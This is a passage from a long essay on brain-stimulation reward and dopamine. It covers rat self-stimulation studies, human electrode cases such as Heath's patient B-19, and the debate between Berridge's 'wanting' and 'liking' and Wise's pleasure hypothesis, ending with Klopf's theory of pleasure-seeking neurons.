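In Stein and Ray's 1959 two-lever experiment, rats that could raise or lower their own current kept it within a narrow band. This counts against the idea, which the story also implies, that a rat will take as much stimulation as it can get. However, Olds suspected that a stronger current also reaches punishing cells. If so, the rats might have been avoiding something unpleasant while still wanting more of the reward.

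Stimulating neurons with light largely avoids this problem. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, trained mice to press for stimulation of dopamine neurons in another part of the midbrain. Unlike mice filling up on food, these mice didn't slow down over time. But when the researchers changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice changed their speed to match, as if they were holding the rate of stimulation steady. They pressed faster when more presses were required, so they hadn't already been pressing as fast as they could.

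The 2015 experiment in Geneva gives weaker support. The mice pressed less often when each press brought more bursts of light, but the total number of bursts they received still rose with the size of the dose. The bursts came at two a second, so the largest dose, 120 bursts, lasted a minute. The mice may have pressed less often partly because they were waiting for the previous stimulation to finish.

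At some brain sites, animals do keep seeking stimulation without tiring of it, but that doesn't mean they seek the strongest stimulation available. Similarly, a person might keep the radio on all day and never want it at full volume.

### How far the story holds

Several laboratories have produced good evidence that rats can pursue the stimulation strongly and for a long time. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats will run uphill and leap over hurdles to reach a lever that stimulates the medial forebrain bundle. With continuous access, they may press for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion.

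It is fair to say that some rats, with electrodes at some sites, will press a lever until they collapse. Getting rats to press until they die is much harder. It required an electrode in the right tract and a schedule that made the rats choose between stimulation and their only meal of the day, which was available for one hour. Even then, four of the ten rats with hypothalamic electrodes kept their weight, so the claim that rats will press a lever until they die describes at most the other six.

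## What did people with such electrodes report?

Unlike rats, people with electrodes in their brains can describe what the current feels like, so their reports were the first real test of the "pleasure center" idea. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, collected many of the early reports. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*, he began implanting electrodes in 1950, mostly in patients from the back wards of the state mental hospital. He left the electrodes in place for a few days to several years.

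Heath usually aimed for the septal area, where Olds and Milner got their 1954 result. But he later acknowledged that the electrode tips were just as often in nearby structures, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge notes in *Pleasures of the brain* (2003). "Septal" is therefore a loose label in Heath's papers, and it's risky to compare his patients with rats that had electrodes at one particular site.

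### Pressing for other reasons

Heath let two patients stimulate themselves and recorded what they told him. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he concluded that patients will stimulate some sites often "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". This conclusion fit poorly with the pleasure-center idea, which Heath strongly supported.

*Physical Control of the Mind* (Delgado, 1969), by José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, suggests some of the reasons. It describes two patients who are very probably Heath's. One was a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator with a button and a counter for each of several points in his brain. He pressed a septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often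 felt impatient and anxious. Pressing the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

He may have been pressing to reach a climax that never came, or to stay awake, as well as for the good feeling. These motives can't be separated by counting presses. Pressing to stay awake would even fit the old drive-reduction theory, because the reward would be relief from a symptom. Delgado's other patient, who had epilepsy, enjoyed stimulating the septal region, which often brought on sexual thoughts.

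### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known patient is a man identified only as B-19. He was 24, with epilepsy and a history of suicidal depression, and the police were holding him for marijuana possession when he agreed to take part. The study was an attempt to change his sexual orientation. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) openly stated that they wanted to use the feelings that stimulation produced to start heterosexual arousal and behaviour.

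Heath gave B-19, for limited periods, a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times on one occasion, 1,500 on another and 900 on a third. Kringelbach and Berridge wrote in *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* (Scientific American, 2012) that the 1,500 presses took place in a single three-hour session. That is about 500 an hour, or one every seven seconds. Olds's rats pressed at about the same rate for current in the dorsal septal area, and more than ten times as fast at the best sites elsewhere. B-19 protested each time Heath took the device away, and pleaded for a few more presses.

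Heath wrote that the current gave the patient "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. The current alone did not bring him to orgasm, even after a thousand presses in a row. This seems to have been typical. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath reported in 1964 that septal stimulation had sexually aroused 54 patients and never produced an orgasm.

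In the last stage of the study, Heath paid a woman $50 to have sex with B-19 while he stimulated B-19's brain. He declared the treatment a success and said that B-19 went on to have a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review of Heath's work casts doubt on this.

The study's purpose makes it weaker evidence that the current felt pleasant. Heath's treatment depended on attaching a pleasant feeling to women, so he had a strong reason to find that the current was pleasant, and he chose which of B-19's words to publish. B-19 had come to him from police custody, and American psychiatry officially classed his sexuality as a disorder, so he may well have told Heath what Heath wanted to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". One useful control would have been a button that, without B-19 knowing,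 delivered no current in some sessions.

The number of presses and the protests are harder to distort. They show that B-19 wanted the current, but that was also true of the rats.

### The woman who tampered with her stimulator

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who came to harm after surgeons put an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation helped her pain a little. Soon after the operation, she noticed that it also produced erotic sensations, which grew stronger if she left the current on at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength.

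Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the clinical description of one woman. At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the stimulation dial, and she continued despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. Over the next two years, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, and became almost completely inactive.

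She also often tampered with the device to get a stronger current, which a rat in a lever box has no opportunity to do. In AI terms, she was acting on her own reward channel. But at times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. She seems to have wanted the current but also to be free of it.

When Portenoy and colleagues tested her in the clinic, she felt an irresistible urge every five to ten minutes to turn the current up to its maximum briefly. She described erotic sensations, often with underlying anxiety, and waves of heat and cold. She also reported extreme thirst and drank large amounts. The left side of her body became weak and partly numb, and her verbal abilities declined. Like B-19, she was strongly aroused but did not reach orgasm.

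### Euphoria at the clinic

Deep brain stimulation is now an established treatment for Parkinson's disease that drugs no longer control well. Clinicians choose the settings and the current runs continuously, so patients rarely have a button to press. But Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's who found that switching his device off and on gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and became fond of it.

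Surgeons often place electrodes for Parkinson's disease in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 4% and 15% of patients with electrodes there develop an abnormally elevated mood. It describes a calm 73-year-old man who, fifteen minutes after a change of settings, was agitated and talkative, flailed his arms and couldn't stop laughing, but denied feeling euphoric. Later he grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. He described himself as "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do".

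Two weeks later the clinicians filmed him while they changed the current step by step. They used a questionnaire on which a lower score means a better mood:

| Setting | Mood score | Excitement (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 51 | 2–3 |
| Stronger current on the right | 43 | 3–4 |
| Extra contact switched on at the left | −4 | 5 |
| Right side turned partly down | −3 | 4 |
| Back to usual settings | 46 | 3 |

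With the extra contact on, he felt ecstatic, paced the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His mood changed immediately, and the change reversed when the clinicians restored the settings. This is much better evidence than Heath's that a current can cause euphoria, although it comes from one man. The feeling was not simply pleasant, and the clinicians skipped some further tests because he was in significant distress.

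His laughter at the earlier visit shows that behaviour can mislead us about feelings. An observer would have called him euphoric, but he said he wasn't. Olds had no such report from his first rat to compare with its "excited and happy look".

### How often the current feels good

Heath's and Portenoy's patients are famous because they pressed so much. Delgado gives a broader picture with results from another group of 65 patients, who had schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. Their doctors tested 643 electrode contacts, mainly in the front part of the brain:

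| Response | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
| In a good mood, often smiling, slightly euphoric | 31 |
| Laughing out loud, euphoric beyond normal limits, wanting more | 8 |
| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction (labelled "orgasm") | 3 |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or outbursts | about 200 |

Stimulation therefore rarely produced intense enjoyment, doing so at 11 of 643 contacts. After stimulation at the three contacts in the "orgasm" row, patients wanted no more for a while. The narcoleptic man, B-19 and Portenoy's patient were never satisfied and kept pressing. Perhaps people press compulsively when the current arouses them without satisfying them, but this is a guess based on very few patients.

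One of Delgado's own patients was an 11-year-old boy with severe epilepsy. He had been silent for five minutes when a burst of current reached a point in his left temporal lobe. "I like those," he told the interviewer, and said they could keep him there longer if they gave him more. He made similar remarks after eight of 16 bursts at that point, and none during the 22 minutes when Delgado's team stimulated other points. Another patient, a 36-year-old woman who, like the boy, did not control the current, said she enjoyed a tingling down her left side "very much".

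Later clinical work also suggests that strong pleasure is unusual. In *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, two-thirds of electrode contacts had no notable effect on mood. Some patients with cluster headaches have had electrodes in the ventral tegmental area, a famous "reward" region where mice press for light that activates their dopamine neurons. *Functional Circuitry Effect of Ventral Tegmental Area Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that high voltages there caused a racing heart, raised blood pressure, double vision and feelings of panic. The electrodes also excite neighbouring fibres, so these effects don't show what activating the dopamine neurons alone would feel like.

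### Wanting or enjoying?

Berridge argues that the current caused "wanting" in B-19 without giving him much pleasure. By "wanting" he means the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it, which he thinks can occur without enjoyment. Someone in this state might suddenly find people and places more attractive and feel a strong urge to press again. If asked to explain it, they might say "I feel good" for lack of better words.

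When Heath asked his patients for details, they tended to repeat "I just feel good". He explained, reasonably, that most people struggle to describe pleasure. Berridge replies that the published accounts lack even simple exclamations of delight. He suspects that Heath inferred pleasure from the patients' button-pressing, as Olds had done with rats. Berridge also bases his reading on experiments in which a current made rats eat more without any sign that they liked the taste more.

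Shizgal held the opposing view. In a 1999 paper that Berridge quotes, he proposed that rewarding stimulation produces a signal of how good the present moment is. The signal encourages the animal to continue what it is doing, and a person who attends to it feels pleasure. If he is right, B-19 pressed because the stimulation felt good, and Heath's description of pleasure and warmth is roughly accurate.

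The missing exclamations are weak evidence for Berridge's reading. Heath published summaries with a few quoted phrases, which could easily have left out a patient's delight. But Heath wanted to show that the current was pleasurable, so he would surely have printed a very enthusiastic remark if he had one. Moan and Heath described B-19's pleasure and euphoria as "subjectively reported", which suggests that they relied on more than his pressing.

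Some later retellings go well beyond this evidence. In the BBC's *The science of addiction* (2020), Heath notices that B-19 doesn't seem to enjoy the experience at all, but Heath's published description contradicts this. Kringelbach and Berridge also overstate the case when they write that they have never found evidence that a patient with these electrodes found them "expressly pleasurable". Delgado reported that the patient with epilepsy enjoyed septal self-stimulation. Kringelbach and Berridge themselves had a patient, an amputee, who felt deep pleasure from brainstem stimulation, although it also relieved the pain in his missing limb. They would fairly say that this was a different site from the classic "pleasure" electrodes, but that doesn't explain the septal patient.

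B-19 probably got some pleasure from the current, but it is much less clear that he got enough to explain 1,500 presses. Portenoy's patient is better evidence for Berridge's view, because anxiety and thirst were so prominent in what she felt. Her requests for help in stopping don't settle the question, since someone who enjoys smoking may also ask for help to quit.

### What so few patients can settle

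One reliable case is enough to show that something can happen. These cases show that a person can stimulate their own brain compulsively and seriously harm their health by doing so, and that electrical stimulation can cause euphoria. They also show that people may stimulate themselves for reasons other than pleasure.

These case reports can't show how common these responses are. Doctors write up striking cases and would rarely report on a patient who tried the button a few times and lost interest. All these patients had electrodes because they were ill. The current eased pain in one and narcolepsy in another, and B-19 was severely depressed. Any of them might have pressed partly for relief, and a healthy person might have felt little or lost interest quickly.

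Berridge rightly thinks that not much follows from "such murky accounts". A proper test would give many patients a button that worked in only some sessions, without telling them which. After each burst, they would rate how pleasant it was and, separately, how much they wanted another. Heath's patients could have answered both questions, but we can't infer either rating from a total of 1,500 presses.

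## How was "wanting" separated from "liking"?

When Kent Berridge began the experiments in the 1980s that led him to separate "wanting" from "liking", he believed, like most reward researchers, that dopamine produces pleasure. The psychologist Roy Wise had developed this idea over the previous few years and had good evidence for it.

### The case for dopamine as pleasure

The first clues came from drug experiments. By the early 1960s, Olds and others had found that some tranquillisers sharply reduced self-stimulation and that amphetamine increased it. These drugs affect both dopamine and a related messenger, noradrenaline, and researchers at first favoured noradrenaline as the explanation. That explanation became less convincing partly because of an experiment with a drug that stops the brain from making noradrenaline. Rats on this drug pressed the lever less because they kept falling asleep.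 When the experimenter woke them, they pressed it again until they dozed off.

Wise's group used pimozide, an antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Wise recalls in the 2008 review *Dopamine and Reward* that rats on pimozide pressed for brain stimulation at their normal rate for the first few minutes, then slowed down or stopped, as rats do when the reward unexpectedly gets weaker. They were still strong and well coordinated. Some leapt out of their box and balanced on the edge of its plywood walls.

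In another test, rats ran down a two-metre alley ten times a day to press a lever that gave them 15 bursts of current. On the dopamine blocker pimozide, they pressed normally for the first six trials, ran normally for seven and left the start box promptly for eight. Wise's colleague George Fouriezos said that pimozide "takes the jolts out of the volts", and Wise took the fact that pressing declined before running as a sign that the current had disappointed the rats.

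Wise and his colleagues found the same pattern with food. They trained rats to press a lever for pellets, then tested them on four separate days with retraining in between. Rats that got no food during the tests pressed about 200 times on the first day, then 100, 50 and 25. Pressing declined similarly in rats that got food while on pimozide. A third group received pimozide in their home cages on the first three test days and could press for food only on the fourth, again on pimozide, when they pressed eagerly. The drug therefore reduced pressing mainly in rats that had already eaten the food while on it, as if they remembered the food as disappointing.

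In 1982 Wise wrote that under dopamine-blocking drugs all of life's pleasures "lose their ability to arouse the animal". He had earlier described dopamine synapses as a place where sensations become what we experience as pleasure, euphoria or "yumminess".

These experiments are good evidence that blocking dopamine weakens a reward's effect on behaviour. But Wise inferred the loss of pleasure from how much the rats worked, much as Olds had inferred its presence. A rat that stops pressing the lever may be enjoying the food less, or it may enjoy the food as much as ever but no longer care about getting more.

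### Reading a rat's face

To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to see how a rat reacts to food that it hasn't had to seek. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren, Olds's former student, published a method for this in 1978. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, writes that they wanted to understand why some treatments make rats eat less. A treated rat might not approach or sample its food, so they couldn't tell from the amount it ate how the food tasted to it.

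Their method, the taste reactivity test, doesn't require the rat to approach food. The experimenter puts a solution straight into the rat's mouth through a thin tube and films its face. Rats respond to sweet solutions by rhythmically sticking out their tongues and licking their paws, and to bitter ones by gaping, shaking their heads and rubbing their chins on the floor. Human babies make different faces to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Apes and monkeys make faces similar to ours, though the resemblance is weaker in more distantly related species.

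In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) infused one millilitre of liquid over a minute while a camera filmed the rat's mouth in a mirror under the transparent floor. They then scored the film in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame. They counted each gape as one event, but counted rhythmic tongue movements once for every two seconds so that one long bout of licking wouldn't dominate the score. They treated ambiguous behaviour, such as letting the liquid drip out, as neutral.

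The reactions depend on more than the chemistry of the taste. If a rat falls ill after tasting something sweet, it may later gape at the same solution. Berridge (2009) points out that the taste is still just as sweet but no longer pleasant. Hunger has the opposite effect, making rats react more positively to food.

Berridge and Robinson use "liking" for what the test measures, a basic evaluation of the taste that usually produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. They use "wanting", or incentive salience, for the motivational pull that Berridge saw in B-19. This pull can also occur without a conscious desire. The quotation marks distinguish both terms from the feelings these words ordinarily describe.

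### Rats that had lost their dopamine

If Wise was right, a rat without dopamine should stop making positive faces at sugar. Berridge, Venier and Robinson tested this in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989). They injected rats' brains with a poison that kills dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating, but their reactions to tastes were essentially the same as before. This didn't fit Wise's explanation, which predicted a shift from positive reactions towards negative ones. It also didn't fit another explanation at the time, that rats without dopamine can't rouse themselves to respond to anything, because then they should have reacted less to every taste.

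But these rats had lost only 85% of their dopamine on average in the part of the brain where the researchers measured it. The researchers had not measured it in the nucleus accumbens, a lower forebrain region that scientists particularly associated with reward. The remaining dopamine might have been enough for normal pleasure.

Berridge and Robinson's 1998 experiment addressed this objection. They injected the poison into 28 rats at a point where the main dopamine pathways run close together, and gave ten others a harmless injection. Two of the poisoned rats died and four soon began to eat again. Twelve of the other 22 still refused all food when the tests ended 17 days after surgery. The researchers kept them alive with liquid food through a stomach tube. They reported results only for these 12, because they wanted to know whether "liking" survived in animals that had lost "wanting".

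The often-quoted 98–99% loss comes from this experiment and applies to the worst-affected rats. In the table, the neostriatum is the larger region next to the accumbens, and each row is a subset of the one above it.

| Rats | Number | Dopamine lost in neostriatum | Dopamine lost in accumbens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that never resumed eating | 12 | 90% | 74% |
| Over 98% lost in neostriatum | 8 | 98.8% | 85% |
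| Over 99% lost in neostriatum and about 99% in accumbens | 3 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The rats that refused food made about as many positive reactions to sugar as the healthy rats. Both groups also reacted more to the stronger of two sugar solutions. With so few animals, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of "liking". The evidence for near-total depletion in both regions comes from three rats. Still, if dopamine is what makes sugar pleasant, these rats should have shown a very large loss of "liking".

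Berridge and Robinson also tested whether the faces were only reflexes. The lower brainstem can produce them by itself, so the poison might have cut it off from a forebrain that no longer enjoyed anything. The researchers gave the rats a new, pleasant taste and then made them ill with lithium chloride. The rats without dopamine learned to gape at the taste, just as healthy rats did. Rats whose brainstem has lost contact with the forebrain can't change their reactions this way, so the forebrain was evidently still evaluating tastes and controlling the face. In a third test, the tranquilliser diazepam increased positive reactions in both groups.

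The lithium test also shows that a rat can learn a new dislike with very little dopamine. Similarly, in a 2005 experiment described in *Dopamine in the Brain*, mice genetically unable to make dopamine could learn which arm of a maze held food, as long as they received caffeine to get them moving. They showed this learning later, when a drug restored their dopamine. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) accordingly treats learning as a third component of reward, separate from both "wanting" and "liking". Wise is more cautious about the mice, because caffeine acts on the same neurons as dopamine and may have partly taken its place.

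### Switching on the current

Removing dopamine had eliminated pursuit and spared "liking". In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tried the reverse, stimulating the lateral hypothalamus in rats. This was close to a direct test of Olds's electrodes, because *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* reported that every rat that ate because of the current also pressed a lever for it at a high rate.

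The current made rats eat avidly, but it didn't seem to make the food taste better to them, as it might have if it worked by producing pleasure. When Berridge and Valenstein infused tastes into the rats' mouths, the current did not increase positive reactions. If anything, it made the rats gape more, a sign of distaste, even at tastes they normally liked.

Berridge and Valenstein measured how the rats reacted to a taste, so their experiment doesn't rule out that the current was pleasant in itself without improving the taste. The result is strong evidence against the idea that these electrodes make food more enjoyable, but weaker evidence against the idea that rats enjoy the current.

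Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, had proposed that self-stimulation at some sites works by exciting neurons that respond to food. They found neurons in monkeys' lateral hypothalamus and a neighbouring region that responded to the sight or taste of food when the monkeys were hungry, but not when they were full. The monkeys stimulated themselves at sites near these neurons, and did so less after eating. The proposal is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys enjoyed the stimulation, because neurons that respond to the sight of food could be involved in wanting it as easily as in enjoying it.

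### Raising dopamine, and raising "liking"

In 2003 Peciña and colleagues raised dopamine more selectively than an electrode can. They used mutant mice whose brains clear dopamine slowly, leaving about 70% more of it between neurons than usual. The mutants ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they set off sooner, paused less and headed more directly for the goal. But when they tasted sugar, they didn't show positive reactions any more often than ordinary mice. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, count this among several studies in which extra dopamine increased the pursuit of rewards without increasing "liking".

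Some researchers accept this result but disagree about what "wanting" is. The psychologist John Salamone argues that dopamine mainly affects how much effort an animal will make. The 2012 review *Putting desire on a budget* reports that in his experiments, changing dopamine did not alter which food rats preferred when both were freely available, but it did matter when they had to work for the better one. If dopamine made attractive food more attractive, one might expect rats to choose it more often even when it was free. Wise calls the disagreement "merely semantic", since a willingness to make an effort is most of what we mean by motivation. I think Salamone's results are more informative than that, because they suggest that dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for a food more than which food it prefers.

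Several drugs strengthen a rat's positive facial reactions, so it is informative when a treatment leaves them unchanged. Morphine injected into the shell of the nucleus accumbens, its outer part, makes rats eat more and react more positively to sweet tastes. Later experiments by Peciña and Berridge traced the increase in "liking" to a spot of about a cubic millimetre within the shell. Elsewhere in the shell, the same kind of drug made rats eat more without "liking" the food more. Diazepam and related tranquillisers also increase "liking", partly by acting on the brainstem.

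Damage to the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the accumbens, can also remove the positive reactions. Rats with this damage refuse food and gape even at sugar. The rats without dopamine also stop eating, but the two groups' facial reactions show that they do so for different reasons.

### When people rate their own pleasure

People can rate how much they want something and how much they enjoy it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites several studies in which lowering dopamine reduced people's ratings of wanting but not of liking, for drugs and other rewards. People with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about such things in daily life. According to Rømer Thomsen and colleagues, people with depression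 or schizophrenia often have trouble pursuing rewards and learning from them, but some of their conscious enjoyment is surprisingly intact.

Wise objects that some of the drug studies used doses too low to test his hypothesis. In the early 1970s, researchers in Sweden reported that pimozide, at doses of up to 20 milligrams, reduced euphoria in regular users who injected 200 milligrams of amphetamine. Two studies in the 1990s found no such reduction, but their subjects were healthy volunteers who took at most 8 milligrams of pimozide and swallowed 10 or 20 milligrams of amphetamine. Wise reasonably doubts that these volunteers felt the same euphoria as the Swedish users. His objection doesn't apply to the milkshake ratings from people with Parkinson's disease, although most people with the disease still have some dopamine.

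In other experiments, people pursued drugs at doses they did not seem to feel. In one, experienced cocaine users could press one button for cocaine or another for salt water. On one day the cocaine dose was too low for them to feel or to measurably affect their hearts. They said that both buttons delivered only salt water and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a dose of morphine that they called a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

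Robinson and Berridge describe this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. It may instead be plain reinforcement, where the dose made users press more often without making the button attractive. Researchers could test this by moving the button or putting an obstacle in front of it and seeing whether users still went after it.

### Addiction without more pleasure

Terry Robinson had been studying sensitisation, in which a drug's effects grow with repeated doses. Rats given amphetamine or cocaine at intervals become more active with each dose, and the drug releases more dopamine in their brains. The change can last months or years after the last dose.

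While Robinson and Berridge thought dopamine produced pleasure, neither saw how sensitisation was related to addiction. On that view, a sensitised addict should enjoy the drug more and might need less of it, which is not what happens. The results from rats without dopamine suggested that dopamine might drive "wanting" instead. If so, sensitisation should make a person want the drug more and more, whether or not they enjoy it more.

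Robinson and Berridge published this idea in 1993 as the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction. The sensitised system overreacts to reminders of the drug, such as a place where the person used to take it, by producing a burst of "wanting", but it isn't constantly overactive. Stress or emotional excitement can make the burst stronger. This would explain why someone may relapse months after withdrawal, even if they sincerely want to stay clean and expect little pleasure from the drug.

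According to the main rival theory, people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief. But withdrawal from cocaine is often mild and fairly short, and people relapse long after it has ended. Their own theory also explains only part of drug use. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge suggest that many of these people never became strongly sensitised.

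There is little evidence that rats come to want brain stimulation more the longer they have it. The theory would imply that they do if it applied to brain stimulation, which activates the same dopamine system. But extra trials did not lead the mice in Geneva to prefer weak stimulation to fat. Stronger stimulation, or selecting the most vulnerable mice, might have given a different result.

In their 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge write that most neuroscientists who study emotion no longer think dopamine causes pleasure. They are judging how their own theory has been received, but they also give recent examples of the old idea. In 2016 the addiction researcher Nora Volkow and her colleagues linked addicts' reduced euphoria to a weaker release of dopamine. Magazine articles that call dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical are still easy to find.

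### Wise's second thoughts

Wise himself gave up the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure. In 2008 he wrote that pleasure is "not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations", since stressful events can raise dopamine too. He also said that his hypothesis had always been mainly about reward as measured by behaviour, which pleasure usually accompanies. In his formal statement of 1982 he did write that the arousal in question is "normally accompanied" by pleasure, which supports his account, but the line about "yumminess" is harder to read that way.

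However, Wise did not accept that blocking dopamine removes "wanting". Rats on haloperidol, another dopamine blocker, ran down an alley for food or heroin at their normal speed on the day they received it. They slowed down the next day, when the drug had worn off and they had only their memory of the reward. If the drug had removed "wanting", the rats should have hesitated on the first day. Wise concluded that it had left their motivation intact but made the reward itself worth less to them.

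I think this result is the hardest for Berridge and Robinson to explain. They could reply that well-trained rats run partly out of habit, and that a moderate dose leaves some dopamine working, whereas rats that have lost nearly all of it seek nothing. But the delay suggests that dopamine also affects what an animal learns from a reward when it arrives. A rat on haloperidol might enjoy its food normally and still fail to register that running was worthwhile.

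### Do the faces measure pleasure?

Wise also doubts that the taste reactivity test measures pleasure. Rats without a cortex make the usual faces, and so do babies born without most of their brain. He thinks the reactions are "more a part of swallowing than of smiling". The lithium test answers part of this objection, since the reaction of a rat with an intact forebrain depends on what it has learned about the taste. The test can't show that the rat feels anything, and Berridge and Robinson don't say that it does.

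Another measure of enjoyment gives a different result for dopamine. Rats drinking from a spout lick in bursts, and the bursts get shorter if the experimenter dilutes the sugar. The 2024 paper *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* notes that drugs which block one family of dopamine receptors also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar had become less sweet. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a 2015 review, this is because a rat has to approach the spout and choose to drink, so its licking depends on motivation as well as enjoyment.

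That reply is sensible, but it would be suspect to claim that "wanting" contaminated every measure that disagreed with the rats' facial reactions. Human ratings provide a separate check because they don't depend on licking or on interpreting a rat's face, and they mostly agree with the taste reactivity results.

*Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) complicates the separation in another way. Researchers recorded dopamine in rats while infusing sugar into their mouths. After the rats learned to associate the taste with illness, the same sugar produced a weaker dopamine response, and rats with weaker responses moved more during the infusion. Dopamine can therefore follow how good or bad a taste currently is, even when the rat has nothing to seek. But a rat that has come to dislike a taste has also stopped wanting it, and the dopamine response could reflect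 either change, so the result doesn't show that dopamine causes "liking".

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further and argues that science can't determine whether animals feel anything when they react. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either, and that people's reports can miss emotional reactions that affect what they do. He describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their mood ratings didn't change, but after happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it. After angry faces they did the opposite. This is a good reason not to treat self-reports as the only evidence of emotion. But it also makes it harder to claim that a rat's positive facial expression means conscious pleasure, since people can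 evidently have emotional reactions without feeling them.

### From pressing to pleasure

Edmund Rolls, who had recorded from the monkeys' neurons in 1980, thinks researchers overstate the separation. In his theory, the same brain systems that evaluate a reward also motivate an animal to get it, so wanting and liking normally go together. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Rolls accepts that blocking dopamine in people can reduce wanting without reducing liking, but argues that the two separate mostly in addiction or when someone artificially interferes with dopamine.

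He is probably right about ordinary life. If a hungry rat presses a lever for sugar, we can fairly safely assume that it likes sugar. But an electrode in the brain is the kind of artificial interference he has in mind, so lever pressing is least reliable as evidence of pleasure in the experiment that made "pleasure centers" famous.

Olds's measurements in the 1950s, from press rates to maze runs, all showed how strongly the rats pursued the current. Those measurements still hold, but showing that the rats also enjoyed the current requires a measure that doesn't depend on how hard they worked for it.

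Berridge and Valenstein's experiment makes it seem less likely that rats felt intense pleasure from electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, where Olds recorded his highest rates. It is weaker evidence about the four rats behind the 1954 result, because their electrodes were in the septal area. Those rats may have enjoyed the current, but they could have pressed just as often if they wanted it without liking it.

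## What does dopamine signal, and how did the answer become tied to machine learning?

The delayed effect of haloperidol on Wise's rats suggests that dopamine is involved in learning from rewards. The leading theory is that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. Computer scientists worked out the mathematics before they knew that dopamine neurons behave this way. Their project began as a test of a theory that every neuron in the brain seeks pleasure.

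### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

Harry Klopf developed the theory at a US Air Force laboratory. *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972) starts from an analogy between brains and societies. Both are networks that learn and keep working when individual members die, so Klopf guessed that a neuron might work like a person. Aristotle had written that all human action aims at happiness. Klopf reasoned that if people are hedonists and neurons are like people, neurons are hedonists too. He admitted that this argument was less than rigorous and turned to experiments for support.

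In Klopf's theory, pleasure for a neuron was excitation, a change in voltage that pushes it towards firing, and pain was inhibition. He proposed that a neuron's connections can change for up to about four seconds after it fires. More excitation during that time strengthens the excitatory connections that had just made it fire, while inhibition strengthens the inhibitory ones. The neuron therefore comes to fire in situations where firing has brought it excitation, which is Thorndike's law applied to a single cell.

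Many biologists thought that animals ultimately seek homeostasis, a steady state in which temperature, blood sugar and so on stay within safe limits. Drive reduction was a theory of this kind. Klopf argued that animals instead try to maximise the excitation of their neurons minus the inhibition. In his scheme, certain brain regions send out excitation as the body moves towards balance and inhibition as it moves away. Animals would then find it rewarding to look after their bodies, but they would also seek stimulation that meets no bodily need.

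Klopf drew little of this from Olds's rat experiments. More than halfway through his report, he cited Olds and Milner's discovery of "pleasure centers" as evidence that the limbic system and hypothalamus contain regions that deliver reinforcement. He took his central idea from Aristotle and his learning rule from Skinner. His main evidence about neurons came from research on epilepsy and from experiments that passed weak currents through the cortex. That evidence was mixed. In studies of nearly 250 neurons, about half of those that changed did so in the opposite direction to his prediction.

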